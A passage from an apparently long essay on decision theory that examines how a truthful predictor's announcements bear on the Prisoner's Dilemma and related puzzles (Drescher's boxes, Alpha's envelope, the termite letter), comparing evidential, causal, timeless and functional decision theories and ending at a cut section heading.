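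Victor Gijsbers gave a diagnosis based on computation, which Takács sets out and defends in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, a preprint from 2024 or later. The argument rests on Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If there were such a program, you could write another that uses it to predict whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite. Gijsbers argues that any predictor that reaches its answers by an algorithm fails in the same way. If a device in the universe can run that algorithm, it can work out the prediction and defy it, even if the predictor announces nothing or is outside the universe.

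In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but denies that all cases of the paradox depend on undecidability, the impossibility of settling a question by any algorithm. In the printing example, with 0 as the default, everyone can work out what will happen. Rummens also thinks that Gijsbers relies on artificial conditions that have little to do with how people deal with each other. Any one-shot game adds a further difficulty, because the agent has a deadline and must finish running Omega's algorithm before she moves. This brings back Lewis and Richardson's question of who can calculate enough.

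Takács attributes the problem to self-prediction. Suppose that a man's brain calculates what he will decide tomorrow and he reads the result on a screen. Reading it changes his brain, so the calculation started from a state his brain is no longer in. Takács concludes that the man can never predict his own decision without influencing it, and so cannot know it in advance. The first claim may be true, but the second does not follow from it. A man who reads that he will accept a million dollars has a slightly different brain from before, and he will still accept the money. His prediction fails only if the change in his brain alters his decision, and the condition *r*(*a*) = *a* tests whether it does.

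### What Omega can know but not say

Suppose a contrarian will defect if Omega says nothing, and she cannot work out what Omega expects. Omega can know that she will defect, and it can seal this prediction in an envelope or tell a bystander who keeps it secret. But it can't truthfully tell her, because hearing "you will defect" would make her cooperate. If Omega instead told her "you will cooperate," she would defect, as Omega expected, but the announcement would be false.

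Rummens describes a predictor in this position as having a correct prediction that it cannot reveal without making it false. Scriven concluded that God can know what we will do only if he keeps us from knowing what he knows or deprives us of the capacity to be contrarians. If we can duplicate God's reasoning, he must do more than stay silent to keep us from knowing his prediction.

Omega can still make some true announcements to a contrarian, who reverses any move that Omega says she will make. If her opponent X always makes the same move, Omega can announce that move. If X is her twin, announcing X's move would amount to announcing hers, but Omega can say, "X will make the same move as you," which is true whatever she does. Omega can also tell her, "If I said you would cooperate, you would defect," because this doesn't say outright which move she will make.

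A problem in which Omega tells a contrarian "you will cooperate" cannot happen as described. Either Omega is wrong, Omega is lying, or the agent fails for once to do the opposite, and the problem doesn't specify which. Ismael compares the last case to a time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather and slips on a banana peel.

A conformist does whatever Omega announces she will do, so Omega can truthfully tell her either that she will cooperate or that she will defect. Ismael gives a similar example of asking a machine, "Is the answer you are about to display 'yes'?" Both "yes" and "no" would be correct, so the machine can display either. Omega's infallibility likewise doesn't determine which prediction it will announce, so a problem involving a conformist must also specify how Omega chooses.

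## The view that the announcement limits you to the outcomes that fit it

When Omega says that X will make the same move as you, some people rule out the two outcomes in which the moves differ, because a true announcement means they won't happen, and pick the better of the two that remain. A participant in the discussion of *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* argued that if the moves will match, you can get 3 from mutual cooperation or 1 from mutual defection, so you should cooperate. By the same reasoning, if Omega had said that the moves would differ, you could get 5 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, so you should defect.

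Armstrong (2013) applied the same idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma in general. *Other prespective on resolving the Prisoner's dilemma* argues that players resolve the dilemma only when they know that the two outcomes in which they choose differently are impossible. Playing against an identical copy of yourself rules those outcomes out, and a contract can rule them out or at least penalize them. One reader objected that a game without those outcomes is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, "it's just Cake or Death". Another agreed, and said that the goal was to replace the dilemma with a choice between cake and death, so that the players choose cake.

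The elimination argument seems best understood as the claim that once you have heard Omega, you are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It doesn't show that cooperating is rational in one. A causal theorist would deny that you have left the dilemma, because X's move still doesn't depend causally on yours.

The table below applies the argument to four announcements. Each cell gives the scores you could still get and, if there is a choice, the better move.

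| Announcement | You know nothing about X | X is a paper marked "Cooperate" | X is a paper marked "Defect" | X is your twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X will make the same move as you" | 3 or 1: cooperate | 3 only | 1 only | 3 or 1: cooperate |
| "X will make the opposite move" | 5 or 0: defect | 5 only | 0 only | Cannot be true |
| "X will cooperate" | 5 or 3: defect | 5 or 3: defect | Cannot be true | 3 only |
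| "X will defect" | 1 or 0: defect | Cannot be true | 1 or 0: defect | 1 only |

When only one score is left, the announcement and your knowledge of X together determine your move. If you know that X is a paper marked "Defect" and Omega says that the moves will differ, you will cooperate and get 0. The elimination argument can't help you avoid this, because there is no other score left to compare with 0.

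### Learning X's move and learning whether the moves match

Kyre, commenting on Armstrong's post, imagined a player with access to an oracle that either answers correctly or stays silent. In many games you would ask it what your opponent will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that answer is useless, because defecting scores more whatever your opponent does. Kyre would instead ask, "will he make the same move as me?" If the oracle answers yes, the only possible outcomes are that you both cooperate or both defect, and you score more if you both cooperate.

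For an agent who follows EDT, learning X's move can reverse a decision to cooperate. Suppose she thinks X will match her move with probability 0.9, which is above the threshold of 5/7, so she plans to cooperate. She will switch to defecting once Omega announces X's move, whichever move it is, and she knows this in advance.

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, argues that such reversals count against EDT. His example is Newcomb's problem, where EDT likewise recommends taking one box before the agent sees what is in the boxes and taking both afterwards. He thinks a rational person's present preferences should already reflect what she expects to prefer once she knows more. An evidential theorist can reply that seeing the contents changes the problem, because the agent's act is then no longer evidence about the money.

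The table has a weak point where Omega tells you that your twin will cooperate. If you are certain about both Omega and the twin, you will cooperate and there is nothing to decide. But the slightest doubt reopens the choice, and what you should do then depends on what you doubt. Suppose you defect. Either X was not really your twin and you get 5, or Omega was wrong and you get 1. If *s* is the probability, given that you defect, that X was not your twin, defecting is worth

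5*s* + 1(1 − *s*) = 1 + 4*s*.

Cooperating is worth very nearly 3, so under EDT you should defect if *s* is more than one half, meaning you trust Omega more than you trust the resemblance between you and X. If you trust the resemblance more, you should cooperate. You can't see this from the case with no doubt at all.

The announcement "X will make the same move as you" is much less sensitive to doubt. One of Armstrong's readers argued that you have a much stronger reason to cooperate if a mismatch is impossible than if it has a probability of 0.01 per cent. Yudkowsky replied that reducing a tiny probability to zero can strengthen the argument only by a tiny amount. With a 99.99 per cent chance of a match, cooperating is worth 2.9997 and defecting 1.0004, so the advantage of cooperating is 1.9993 instead of 2. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* similarly argues that it is irrational to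 treat a predictor who is certainly correct as a special case, and that the temptation to do so is a known cognitive illusion.

### An opponent who may be a twin or a piece of paper

Usually you won't know what X is. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that X is your twin, a 40 per cent chance that it is a paper marked "Cooperate", and a 40 per cent chance that it is a paper marked "Defect". Suppose too that, before Omega speaks, your move is no evidence about which of these X is.

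Without an announcement, EDT recommends defecting. If you cooperate, X cooperates in the twin case and the "Cooperate" case, so your expected payoff is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If you defect, X cooperates only in the "Cooperate" case, so your expected payoff is 5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.6.

Now Omega says that X will make the same move as you. The evidential value of an act is the sum, over the kinds of opponent X might be, of

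P(kind | act and match) × your score.

If you cooperate, a match rules out the paper marked "Defect". The other two possibilities had a combined probability of 0.6, so the twin now has probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 and the paper marked "Cooperate" has 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. You score 3 against either, so cooperating is worth

1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 3 = 3.

If you defect, a match rules out the paper marked "Cooperate". The twin again has probability 1/3, the paper marked "Defect" has 2/3, and defecting is worth

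1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.

The initial probabilities don't affect the result. Suppose there is no chance of a twin, and 999 papers in every 1,000 are marked "Defect". Cooperating is still worth 3 and defecting 1, because if you cooperate and the moves match, you must have drawn the rare paper marked "Cooperate". You should think it very unlikely that you will cooperate, but EDT still recommends it. The calculation fails only if every possible X is certain to defect, because cooperating then has probability zero given the announcement, and its value is undefined under EDT.

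Someone in the *Timeless Decision Theory* thread reached the same advice by a different route. He saw no reason to think a paper marked "Defect" more likely than one marked "Cooperate", so he thought that the two cancelled out. That left the chance that X was a copy of him, and cooperating would help against a copy. He later corrected this, crediting the participant who had put forward the elimination argument. The papers don't cancel, he now said, but actually make cooperating the better choice. (Another participant suggested adding an opponent who always does the opposite of what you do, which would be a reason to defect. He withdrew the suggestion when someone pointed out that Omega's announcement already excludes such an opponent.)

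The correction is right if you calculate as EDT does. But the first version of the argument, with the twin deciding the matter, appeals to people who don't believe that their move has anything to do with what is written on a piece of paper, and for them it doesn't work. Suppose you thought before the announcement that you were equally likely to cooperate or defect. Hearing that the moves match then makes the three kinds of X equally likely. If you treat the papers as fixed and let only the twin's move follow yours, you get these scores:

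| | X is your twin | X is a paper marked "Cooperate" | X is a paper marked "Defect" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| You defect | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2⅓ |

Defecting is better on average. The papers' effects don't cancel out here either, since you gain 2 by defecting against one paper and 1 by defecting against the other. If the papers are equally likely, cooperating is better only if the probability of a twin exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. So unless you think a twin is fairly likely, the case for cooperating depends on letting the paper's contents vary with your move.

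### Whether the reason for the match matters

The participant who made the elimination argument said that once you know your move and X's are correlated, the reasons for the correlation are irrelevant. DanielLC, a commenter on Armstrong's post, also cared only about whether the decisions correlate: "I don't care which way the causal chain points."

Another of Armstrong's readers, christopheg, objected to the usual argument that you should defect because defecting scores more whatever X does. He said this works only if the two moves are statistically independent, which is a much stronger assumption than that neither move causes the other. Two traders who never communicate may still buy the same shares because they have the same information and similar training.

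He is right that moves can be correlated without a causal link between them. But a causal theorist can accept that the moves are correlated, since she needs to assume only that X's move would have been the same if you had acted differently. The example of the traders doesn't show that this assumption is false, because if one of them had sold, the other would still have bought.

So the defence is right about what to expect. If you cooperate after hearing that the moves match, you can expect 3, whether X is a twin or a paper. But the defence doesn't settle whether that expectation should guide your choice, which is the old dispute between EDT and CDT. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma are the only realistic Newcomb problems that Ahmed accepts, and neither theory's advice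 about them is obviously wrong. The defence looks worse in some cases its critics raise, such as an opponent known to be a paper marked "Defect", or an announcement that your answer will match some digit of pi.

### Whether an excluded outcome is out of your power

The elimination argument assumes that you can't get the 5 for defecting against a cooperator. But the announcement implies only that you won't get it, and people often fail to get things they could have had.

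Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, gives an example with the same structure as "X will make the same move as you". It is Christmas Eve, and there is one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. You can put a decorative sticker on either gift, which has no effect on who opens which. An oracle who sees the future tells you that the gift you put the sticker on contains the toy. If you eliminate the outcomes that contradict the oracle, either you put the sticker on your own gift and get the toy, or you put it on your sister's and she gets the toy, so you should put it on your own. EDT agrees. Gallow, who defends CDT, thinks you have no reason to put the sticker on one gift rather than the other, because Santa has already packed them and a sticker can't change what is inside.

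Gallow supports this by imagining someone who can see inside the gifts while your sister makes the choice. If she pays $90 to put the sticker on her own gift, the observer will think she has wasted her money, whether the gift contains the toy or the coal. Gallow argues that you control what it is reasonable for you to believe about the toy, and mistake this for control over the toy.

You can accept elimination here without being an evidential theorist. Gallow discusses a proposal by Christopher Hitchcock that gives the same advice as CDT in ordinary Newcomb problems but recommends putting the sticker on your own gift. You first suppose that you perform the act, as a causal theorist would, and then take account of what the oracle said. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, you might start by thinking X equally likely to cooperate or defect. When you suppose that you cooperate, both possibilities remain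 open. The news that the moves match then rules out X's defection, so you expect 3. Likewise, you expect 1 if you defect. The proposal departs from CDT only when your information comes from the future events themselves, so whether it does so in Omega's case depends on how Omega knows that the moves match.

Gallow also gives a case in which an excluded outcome seems well within your power. You can flip a black coin or a white one. The black coin lands heads two times in three, and flipping it commits you to a bet that pays $90 on heads and costs you $90 on tails. The white coin lands tails two times in three and involves no bet. The oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails. By elimination, flipping black loses $90 and flipping white loses nothing, so you should flip white. But if you do flip white, the oracle was talking about the white coin. You have then turned down a bet worth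 $30 on average without learning anything about how the black coin would have landed.

An evidential theorist can accept this description. She compares acts by what you should expect given that you perform each one, not by what you have the power to bring about, so she doesn't have to claim that an excluded outcome is out of your power. Of the people who hear the oracle, everyone who flips the black coin loses $90 and everyone who flips the white one loses nothing. Likewise, among people whom Omega has truthfully told that the moves match, those who cooperate get 3 and those who defect get 1. It may be true that someone who cooperated would have got 5 by defecting, but nobody who hears the announcement gets 5.

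This answer also explains why an evidential theorist shouldn't take elimination too literally. In another of Gallow's cases, you can have $1 or $100, and the oracle says you will take the $1. Elimination leaves only the outcome in which you take the $1. Gallow says you should take the $100, since knowing what you will do doesn't make it inevitable. EDT gives the same advice if you doubt the oracle at all, because if you take the $100, the oracle was wrong and you have $100.

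The appeal to what people actually collect also has a difficulty, which Arntzenius shows with a series of baseball bets. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 per cent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each game, a perfect predictor tells Mary, who follows EDT, whether she will win her bet. If she hears that she will win, she can expect to win $1 on the Yankees or $2 on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she can expect to lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. If she ignored the predictor and always bet on the Yankees, she would gain an average of 70 cents a game.

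*Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012) defends EDT by arguing that Arntzenius's betting example is subtly incoherent. Arntzenius has to assume that the causal bettor has no opinion about which bet he will make. A bettor who knew that he always backed the Yankees would infer from "you will lose" that the Red Sox were about to win, and he would want to switch.

Even if the example is coherent, it doesn't show that Mary compares her options wrongly after any particular announcement. Red Sox backers lose less than Yankees backers when both hear that they will lose, and win more when both hear that they will win. Red Sox backers do worse overall because they hear that they will lose in nine games out of ten, while Yankees backers hear that they will win in nine out of ten. Elimination takes the announcement as given, so it leaves out how your way of betting affects which announcement you are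 likely to hear.

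## The view that it matters how the predictor learned of the match

Yudkowsky thought the reason for a match matters, whereas the elimination argument treats it as irrelevant. In the comments to *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, he pointed out that Omega might have simulated you and Agent X separately and then noticed that the results agreed. You and X could have reached the same move for unrelated reasons, and X could even be "just a piece of paper with 'Defect' written on it". If you had cooperated, the paper would still have read "Defect" and you would have scored 0, so he thought the announcement alone was no reason to cooperate.

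But Omega might instead have learned of the match by studying your program and X's and proving that they return the same output, without finding out what that output is. In that case, Yudkowsky thought, you could treat X's move as depending on yours. Omega can't give such a proof about a paper marked "Defect". To prove that your program agrees with the paper, it would have to prove that your program defects, and then it would know the output.

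### Two graphs for the same announcement

Yudkowsky used causal graphs of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Each point in the graph stands for a fact, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. To find out what would follow if some fact had been different, you change that fact, recalculate everything its arrows lead to, and leave the rest of the graph as it was. Timeless decision theory (TDT) adds a point for the output of your decision procedure, with arrows to your move and to any simulation of you.

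Suppose Omega simulated you, read X's paper and compared the two. One arrow runs from your decision to the simulation, and another runs from the paper to Omega's reading of it. The simulation and the reading both lead to the comparison, which leads to the announcement. If your decision had been different, the simulation would have differed too, the comparison would have shown a mismatch, and Omega would not have made the announcement. But no arrow leads from your decision to the paper, so the paper would have stayed the same. With the paper fixed, defecting scores more whatever is on it, so you should defect.

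Now suppose Omega proved from the two programs that their outputs agree. The graph then has a direct link between your decision and X's. If you suppose that your program returns "cooperate", you must also suppose that X's does. You are then comparing a payoff of 3 with a payoff of 1, so you should cooperate.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, once something has finished computing your decision and the result has affected the physical world, you draw a boundary around that computation in your causal graph. Anything that anyone learns from the result goes into the graph as a causal descendant of it. You can't then reason backwards from that descendant and suppose that your decision changes the other facts that helped produce it.

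The rule doesn't turn TDT into CDT, because TDT still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Omega has also computed your decision there before you act, but it filled the box *because of* the result, whereas nobody wrote the paper because of a simulation of you. The box is a descendant of the simulation, so its contents still vary with your decision.

The announcement can also matter as evidence about what X is. Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that X is your twin and a 35 per cent chance of each paper, and that you are as likely to cooperate as to defect. A twin always matches you and each paper matches you half the time, so after the announcement the odds are 30 : 17.5 : 17.5, and the probability of a twin has risen to about 46 per cent. This is just above 3/7 (about 43 per cent), the threshold above which cooperating is better if the papers are equally likely and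 you treat them as fixed. In the earlier example, which started at 20 per cent, the probability stayed below that threshold.

### Drescher's boxes and the distant digit of pi

The problem that led Yudkowsky to this rule came from Drescher's post and is a version of the transparent boxes. The predictor works out whether you would take only the large box if you saw the million in it. Separately, it works out whether a very distant digit of pi is zero. It tells you which digit it chose, but you can't calculate it, so you give it a 10 per cent chance of being zero. The predictor puts the million in the large box if the answer to exactly one of these questions is yes (an "xor" condition).

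| If you saw the million, you would take | Digit is not zero | Digit is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Only the large box | Box is full | Box is empty |
| Both boxes | Box is empty | Box is full |

Yudkowsky had told Drescher that a computation depends on your decision if supposing different outputs for your decision lets you infer something new about the computation's result. By this test, the digit depends on your decision. Since you can see the million, you infer that the digit is not zero if you suppose that you take one box, and that it is zero if you suppose that you take both. An agent who badly wanted the digit to be zero would therefore take both boxes to make it zero. Drescher regarded this as plainly wrong, because nobody has any choice about a digit of pi.

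He suggested imagining many trials with different people and different digits. Of 1,000 people who would take only the large box, about 100 will have a zero digit, and about 900 will see the million. Of 1,000 people who would take both, about 100 will also have a zero, but only those 100 will see the million. Being willing to take both boxes doesn't change the digits, and it costs most people the money.

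One participant was not convinced. He had already seen the million, and everyone who sees it and takes both boxes has a zero, so he asked whether taking both would be choosing to have a zero. Drescher answered that it would not, if taking both would have meant that the box was probably empty. The participant was comparing only people who had seen the million, just as the elimination argument compares only people who have heard the announcement.

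In a reply about X, a commenter wrote that if Omega tells you your answer will be the same as the Nth digit of pi, this doesn't allow you to choose that digit. The Prisoner's Dilemma is similar. Suppose X has instructions to cooperate if a certain distant digit of pi is even and to defect if it is odd. Someone who hears that the moves will match, and cooperates so that X will cooperate, is trying to make the digit even.

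A related puzzle replaces the announcement with a coincidence you can see for yourself. In *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, Omega puts a prime number in the second box if it predicts that you will take only that box, and a composite number if it predicts that you will take both. The number in the box is 1033, and a separate lottery has randomly drawn the same number. Your choice may therefore seem to determine whether the lottery's number is prime, although the draw did not depend on you.

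Yudkowsky thought that, without some restriction, your decision would appear to control the price of fish and the weather too. Anyone who had worked out your decision could tell you whether exactly one of "you will cooperate" and "it is raining" was true. You could then infer the weather from your choice, but your choice wouldn't affect the weather.

### Drescher's objections

Yudkowsky saw two ways to repair TDT. One was to explain which mathematical facts make others true, so that you could say what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. It seems natural that changing your decision would change the truth of the xor statement and leave the digit unchanged. But he admitted that your decision is ultimately as constant as the digit, and that changing either makes the mathematics inconsistent. The other way, which he preferred, was to treat mathematical knowledge differently depending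 on whether you get it by reasoning or by observing something physical. The boundary rule came from this approach.

Drescher thought the rule was circular, because it requires an arrow wherever a physical fact depends on your decision, but TDT needed the rule to determine what depends on your decision. Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing inference from causation. You can infer an earthquake from a burglar alarm, or the reverse, but the alarm doesn't cause the earthquake. He proposed a network of mathematical facts, in which inferences run in both directions, with a causal graph built on top of it. When you suppose a different decision, you first work out its mathematical consequences and then follow the arrows to the physical ones. Anything you learned by observing an effect of your decision stays in the causal graph.

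This explains how to calculate once you have the graph, but it doesn't fully answer Drescher, because you still have to decide which facts go in which layer. Yudkowsky said he knew what answer he wanted for the digit and was looking for a principled set-up that would produce it. He found the rule "a bit ad-hoc", but thought it counted in the rule's favour that it also handled the paper marked "Defect", a case he hadn't had in mind when he started.

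Drescher also doubted that anyone could separate learning by proof from learning by observation. Suppose you give a conjecture to a theorem-proving program and it prints "true". You have observed a screen, but the program reached its answer by mathematical reasoning, and a theory that had you ignore such results would lead to worse mistakes. Or suppose the predictor has simulated the whole universe and tells you, as a mathematical fact about the laws and initial conditions, that the million is in the box. You can then know it's there without looking. Drescher added that you could regard the universe itself as a computer working out its own future, which would make every observation the result of mathematical reasoning.

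The theorem prover seems to me the less damaging of these examples, because its proof needn't involve your decision at all. The simulated universe is a harder case because it contains you. Whoever ran it has computed your decision, so Yudkowsky's rule would apply even though you received the result as a piece of mathematics. This suggests that the rule depends on whether someone has already computed your decision, which is how he stated the underlying principle, and that the contrast between proof and observation is only a rough guide to this.

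A commenter proposed a simpler rule, which would forbid inferring one mathematical fact from another by way of a physical fact. The following game shows that this rule forbids too much. You pick 0, 1 or 2, and a hidden calculation produces a number *E*, which is also 0, 1 or 2. You win 1, 10 or 100 if the remainder when *E* plus your pick is divided by 3 is 0, 1 or 2, respectively. A perfect predictor subtracts your pick from *E*, and a display shows the remainder when the result is divided by 3.

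If the display shows 0, *E* equals your pick. Picking 1 then means that *E* is 1 and you win 100. If you pick 0, *E* is 0 and you would have done better with 2, and if you pick 2, *E* is 2 and you would have done better with 0. Picking one more than the display shows (and 0 when it shows 2) always wins 100. An agent who is not allowed to infer anything about *E* from the display has to guess, and wins 37 on average. So a good rule has to let you learn about *E* from your expected pick while treating *E* as unaffected by your pick.

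Yudkowsky acknowledged a difficulty of this kind. Suppose you must pick red or green, and you hear that a simulation of you, given the same information, picked the wrong colour and was shot. Whichever colour you choose, you infer that the other is right. The right colour is a fixed background fact, but your belief about it changes whenever you change your mind. Yudkowsky said it wasn't entirely clear how to reconcile this with TDT. Drescher thought that both colours were equally bad on the available information and that you might as well toss a coin.

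Wei Dai showed how UDT handles the boxes without the boundary rule. The agent chooses her response to a full box before taking into account that it is full, so for her the digit is still independent of her choice. Suppose she values a zero at $1 billion and takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty. If she would take one box on seeing the million, her expected value is

0.1 × $1,000,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $100,900,100.

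If she would take both, it is

0.1 × $1,001,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,101,000.

The billion adds the same $100 million to each, so she should take one box. Drescher agreed with the answer but thought UDT might be assuming it. Dai had described the problem as a short program that called the agent's procedure twice, once for the prediction and once for the act. Drescher wrote another program in which the prediction used a separate procedure that in fact gave the same answer. The two programs describe the same events, but the second implies that the prediction would have stayed the same if the agent had acted differently, which would make taking both boxes the better choice.

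Another participant replied that two descriptions that can give different results are not equivalent, so the problem must be underspecified. Drescher answered that the physical facts were fully specified and that the decision theory should determine what would follow from each choice. He asked for a single statement of the revised TDT, with every sense of "depends" defined precisely. Yudkowsky did not provide one in the thread.

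### The £10 note and Alpha's envelope

*Omega's subcontracting to Alpha* (Armstrong 2010) simplifies Drescher's problem. Your friend Alpha has tossed a coin to decide whether to put £1,000,000 in an envelope or leave it empty, and has sent you the envelope. Before you open it, Omega appears, offers you £10 and says that it predicted you would refuse the £10 if and only if the million is in the envelope. You keep the envelope whether or not you take the £10.

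Omega can say this only when it is true, so your response to the offer affects when you meet Omega. If Omega appears whenever it can truthfully say this, the possible results are as follows.

| On hearing the offer, you would | Million in the envelope | Envelope empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the £10 | Omega stays away: £1,000,000 | Omega comes: £10 | £500,005 |
| Refuse the £10 | Omega comes: £1,000,000 | Omega stays away: £0 | £500,000 |

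Many readers wanted to refuse. Among those who meet Omega, everyone who refuses has a million pounds and everyone who accepts has £10. One commenter argued that he was neither a determined taker nor a determined refuser, so when Omega appeared he still had an even chance of the million, and refusing would secure it. Someone replied that if he would predictably refuse, he was already a refuser, whether or not he knew it.

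Vladimir Nesov compared refusal with selling lottery winners a dietary supplement you also take. The sales make people who take the supplement more likely to be winners, but they don't improve your chance of winning. Another reader changed his mind when he noticed that Alpha gives him the million in the same fraction of cases whatever he does about the £10.

CDT recommends taking the £10, because refusing it can't put money in an envelope. EDT recommends refusing, because once you have heard Omega, refusing is conclusive evidence that the envelope contains a million. FDT agrees with CDT here, because Alpha's coin, unlike Omega's appearance, doesn't depend on what your decision procedure returns.

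Yudkowsky also took the money. He reasoned that if he were the sort of person who refused, Omega would have said something else, and the coin (or the digit of pi that Alpha might have used in its place) would have been the same. He added that he couldn't quite say how to compute this formally. Nesov did offer a formula. Let *A* be 1 if the envelope is full and 0 if not, let *t* be 1 if you take the note and 0 if you refuse, and let *O*(*t*) be 1 if Omega appears to someone who would respond in that way. Your payoff is then

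1,000,000 × *A* + 10 × *t* × *O*(*t*).

Taking the note can never give you less. But this result depends on treating *A* as a constant in the formula, when it might have been a function of *t*. That choice is hard to dispute for a coin, but Drescher had asked what justifies it in general, and the formula doesn't provide a justification.

The same calculation applies to X when X is a piece of paper. Suppose half the papers are marked "Cooperate" and half "Defect", Omega announces a match whenever it can do so truthfully, and you defect if you hear nothing. If you would cooperate on hearing of a match, Omega announces one for the "Cooperate" papers. You score 3 against those and 1 against the rest, for an average of 2. If you would defect, Omega announces a match for the "Defect" papers. You score 1 against those and 5 against the rest, for an average of 3. So cooperators do better than defectors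 among those who hear the announcement, but defectors do better on average over all the papers.

### The termite letter

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue against EDT with a similar problem, usually called XOR blackmail, from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how you would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will not pay. You learn all this from the letter.

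Under EDT, you should pay. Given the letter, the probability of termites is zero if you pay and one if you refuse, and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Under CDT, you should refuse, because paying won't remove any termites. Under FDT, you should also refuse, because the output of your decision procedure doesn't affect whether the house has termites. It affects only the circumstances in which you receive the letter.

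Suppose that one house in ten has termites and that the predictor sends the letter whenever its conditions allow. Someone who would pay loses $1,000,000 in one case out of ten and $1,000 in the other nine, an average of $100,900. Someone who would refuse loses an average of $100,000. Before any letter arrives, an agent who follows EDT would rather be a refuser, because how she responds to letters is not yet evidence about termites, but she pays once she has the letter.

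In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky (signing as EY) objects to the word "blackmail" because the predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to. He notes that the predictor can find houses without termites and write to all the owners who follow EDT and can afford $1,000. An owner who follows CDT or FDT receives the letter only if she has termites, so for her it is a free and valuable warning.

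An evidential theorist can again point out that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose far less. But the predictor produces that pattern by choosing whom to write to, and it can keep collecting money as long as people treat the pattern as a reason to pay. The case is therefore strong evidence against letting every correlation guide your choice, but weaker evidence for FDT in particular, because CDT also recommends not paying.

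The theories differ more when the cases in this section are put together. In the second row, Omega has proved that X's program is equivalent to yours. In the third, you can see the million and want the digit to be zero.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega compared your move with X's, and X is probably a paper | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Omega proved that your program and X's agree | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
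| Drescher's boxes | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| Alpha's envelope | Take the £10 | Refuse it | Take the £10 |
| Termite letter | Refuse to pay | Pay | Refuse to pay |

CDT's answers follow from the causal graph alone. FDT also needs an account of dependence that includes the program in the second row but not the paper in the first.

### What makes one computation depend on another

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation they need *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, as the calculators on Mars and Venus do, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. A coincidental match doesn't count. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other, because buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink. A paper marked "Defect" likewise matches a defector only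 by coincidence.

The definition is narrower than FDT requires. A predictor doesn't have to run the same function as you, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by supposing that the predictor contains an accurate representation of your function. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the relation more directly. The predictor has its own decision function, which takes yours as an input, so its output varies with yours even though the two functions are different. An opponent who isn't your twin but reads your program and copies your move would therefore count as depending on you.

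The paper also compares modelling someone's decision function with judging her by her reputation, which makes dependence a matter of degree. If X guessed your move from what people say about you, it is unclear how much you should suppose X's move would change with yours. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an imperfect model weakens the connection without removing it.

Their formal version shows where the difficulty lies. Let *V* be the value of the outcome, *P* your probabilities, *G* a graph of what depends on what, and *x* your observations. CDT chooses the act *a* with the highest expected value of *V* after setting your physical act to *a*:

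E[*V* | do(act = *a*), *x*].

FDT sets the output of the decision procedure instead:

E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)].

FDT treats an announcement as an input to the agent's procedure, so an agent who hears one doesn't hold it fixed while she compares her acts. She considers what would happen if her procedure returned *a* whenever it received that announcement. In that case, Omega might not have made the announcement.

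The graph *G* is an input to the formula. FDT recommends cooperating if *G* contains an arrow from your procedure to X's move, and defecting otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares said that Pearl had explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but that nobody had done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They called this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT and were not sure that Pearl's framework could accommodate a solution.

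They considered letting the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, so that she need not suppose a false output for her own, but this doesn't avoid the problem. The predictor has predicted the function she actually uses, so she would have to imagine every predictor of that function behaving as if it had predicted the other one. To do that, she must already know which things in the world are predicting her.

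## The view that if you would defy the announcement, it is never made

Omega might never make an announcement that you would defy, and some people take this as permission to defy Omega. On their view, if you don't like what Omega might tell you, you should resolve to act against it, because a truthful Omega would foresee your defiance and never make the announcement.

The plan works well against a twin. Suppose Omega will tell you both which move you will make. If you would do whatever Omega announces, you may both hear "you will defect" and get 1 each. If you would cooperate even after hearing that, you will both hear "you will cooperate" and get 3 each, so you never have to carry out the defiant part of the plan.

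On this view you choose a whole policy, and the act follows from it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call this "policy selection" in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They wanted a decision procedure that artificial systems could approximate, and thought neither of the two standard formulations of decision theory could describe one. They treat policy selection and logical counterfactuals, the kind of supposition about a program's output that FDT relies on, as two recent insights that point towards a better theory.

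### Cooperating against a paper marked "Defect"

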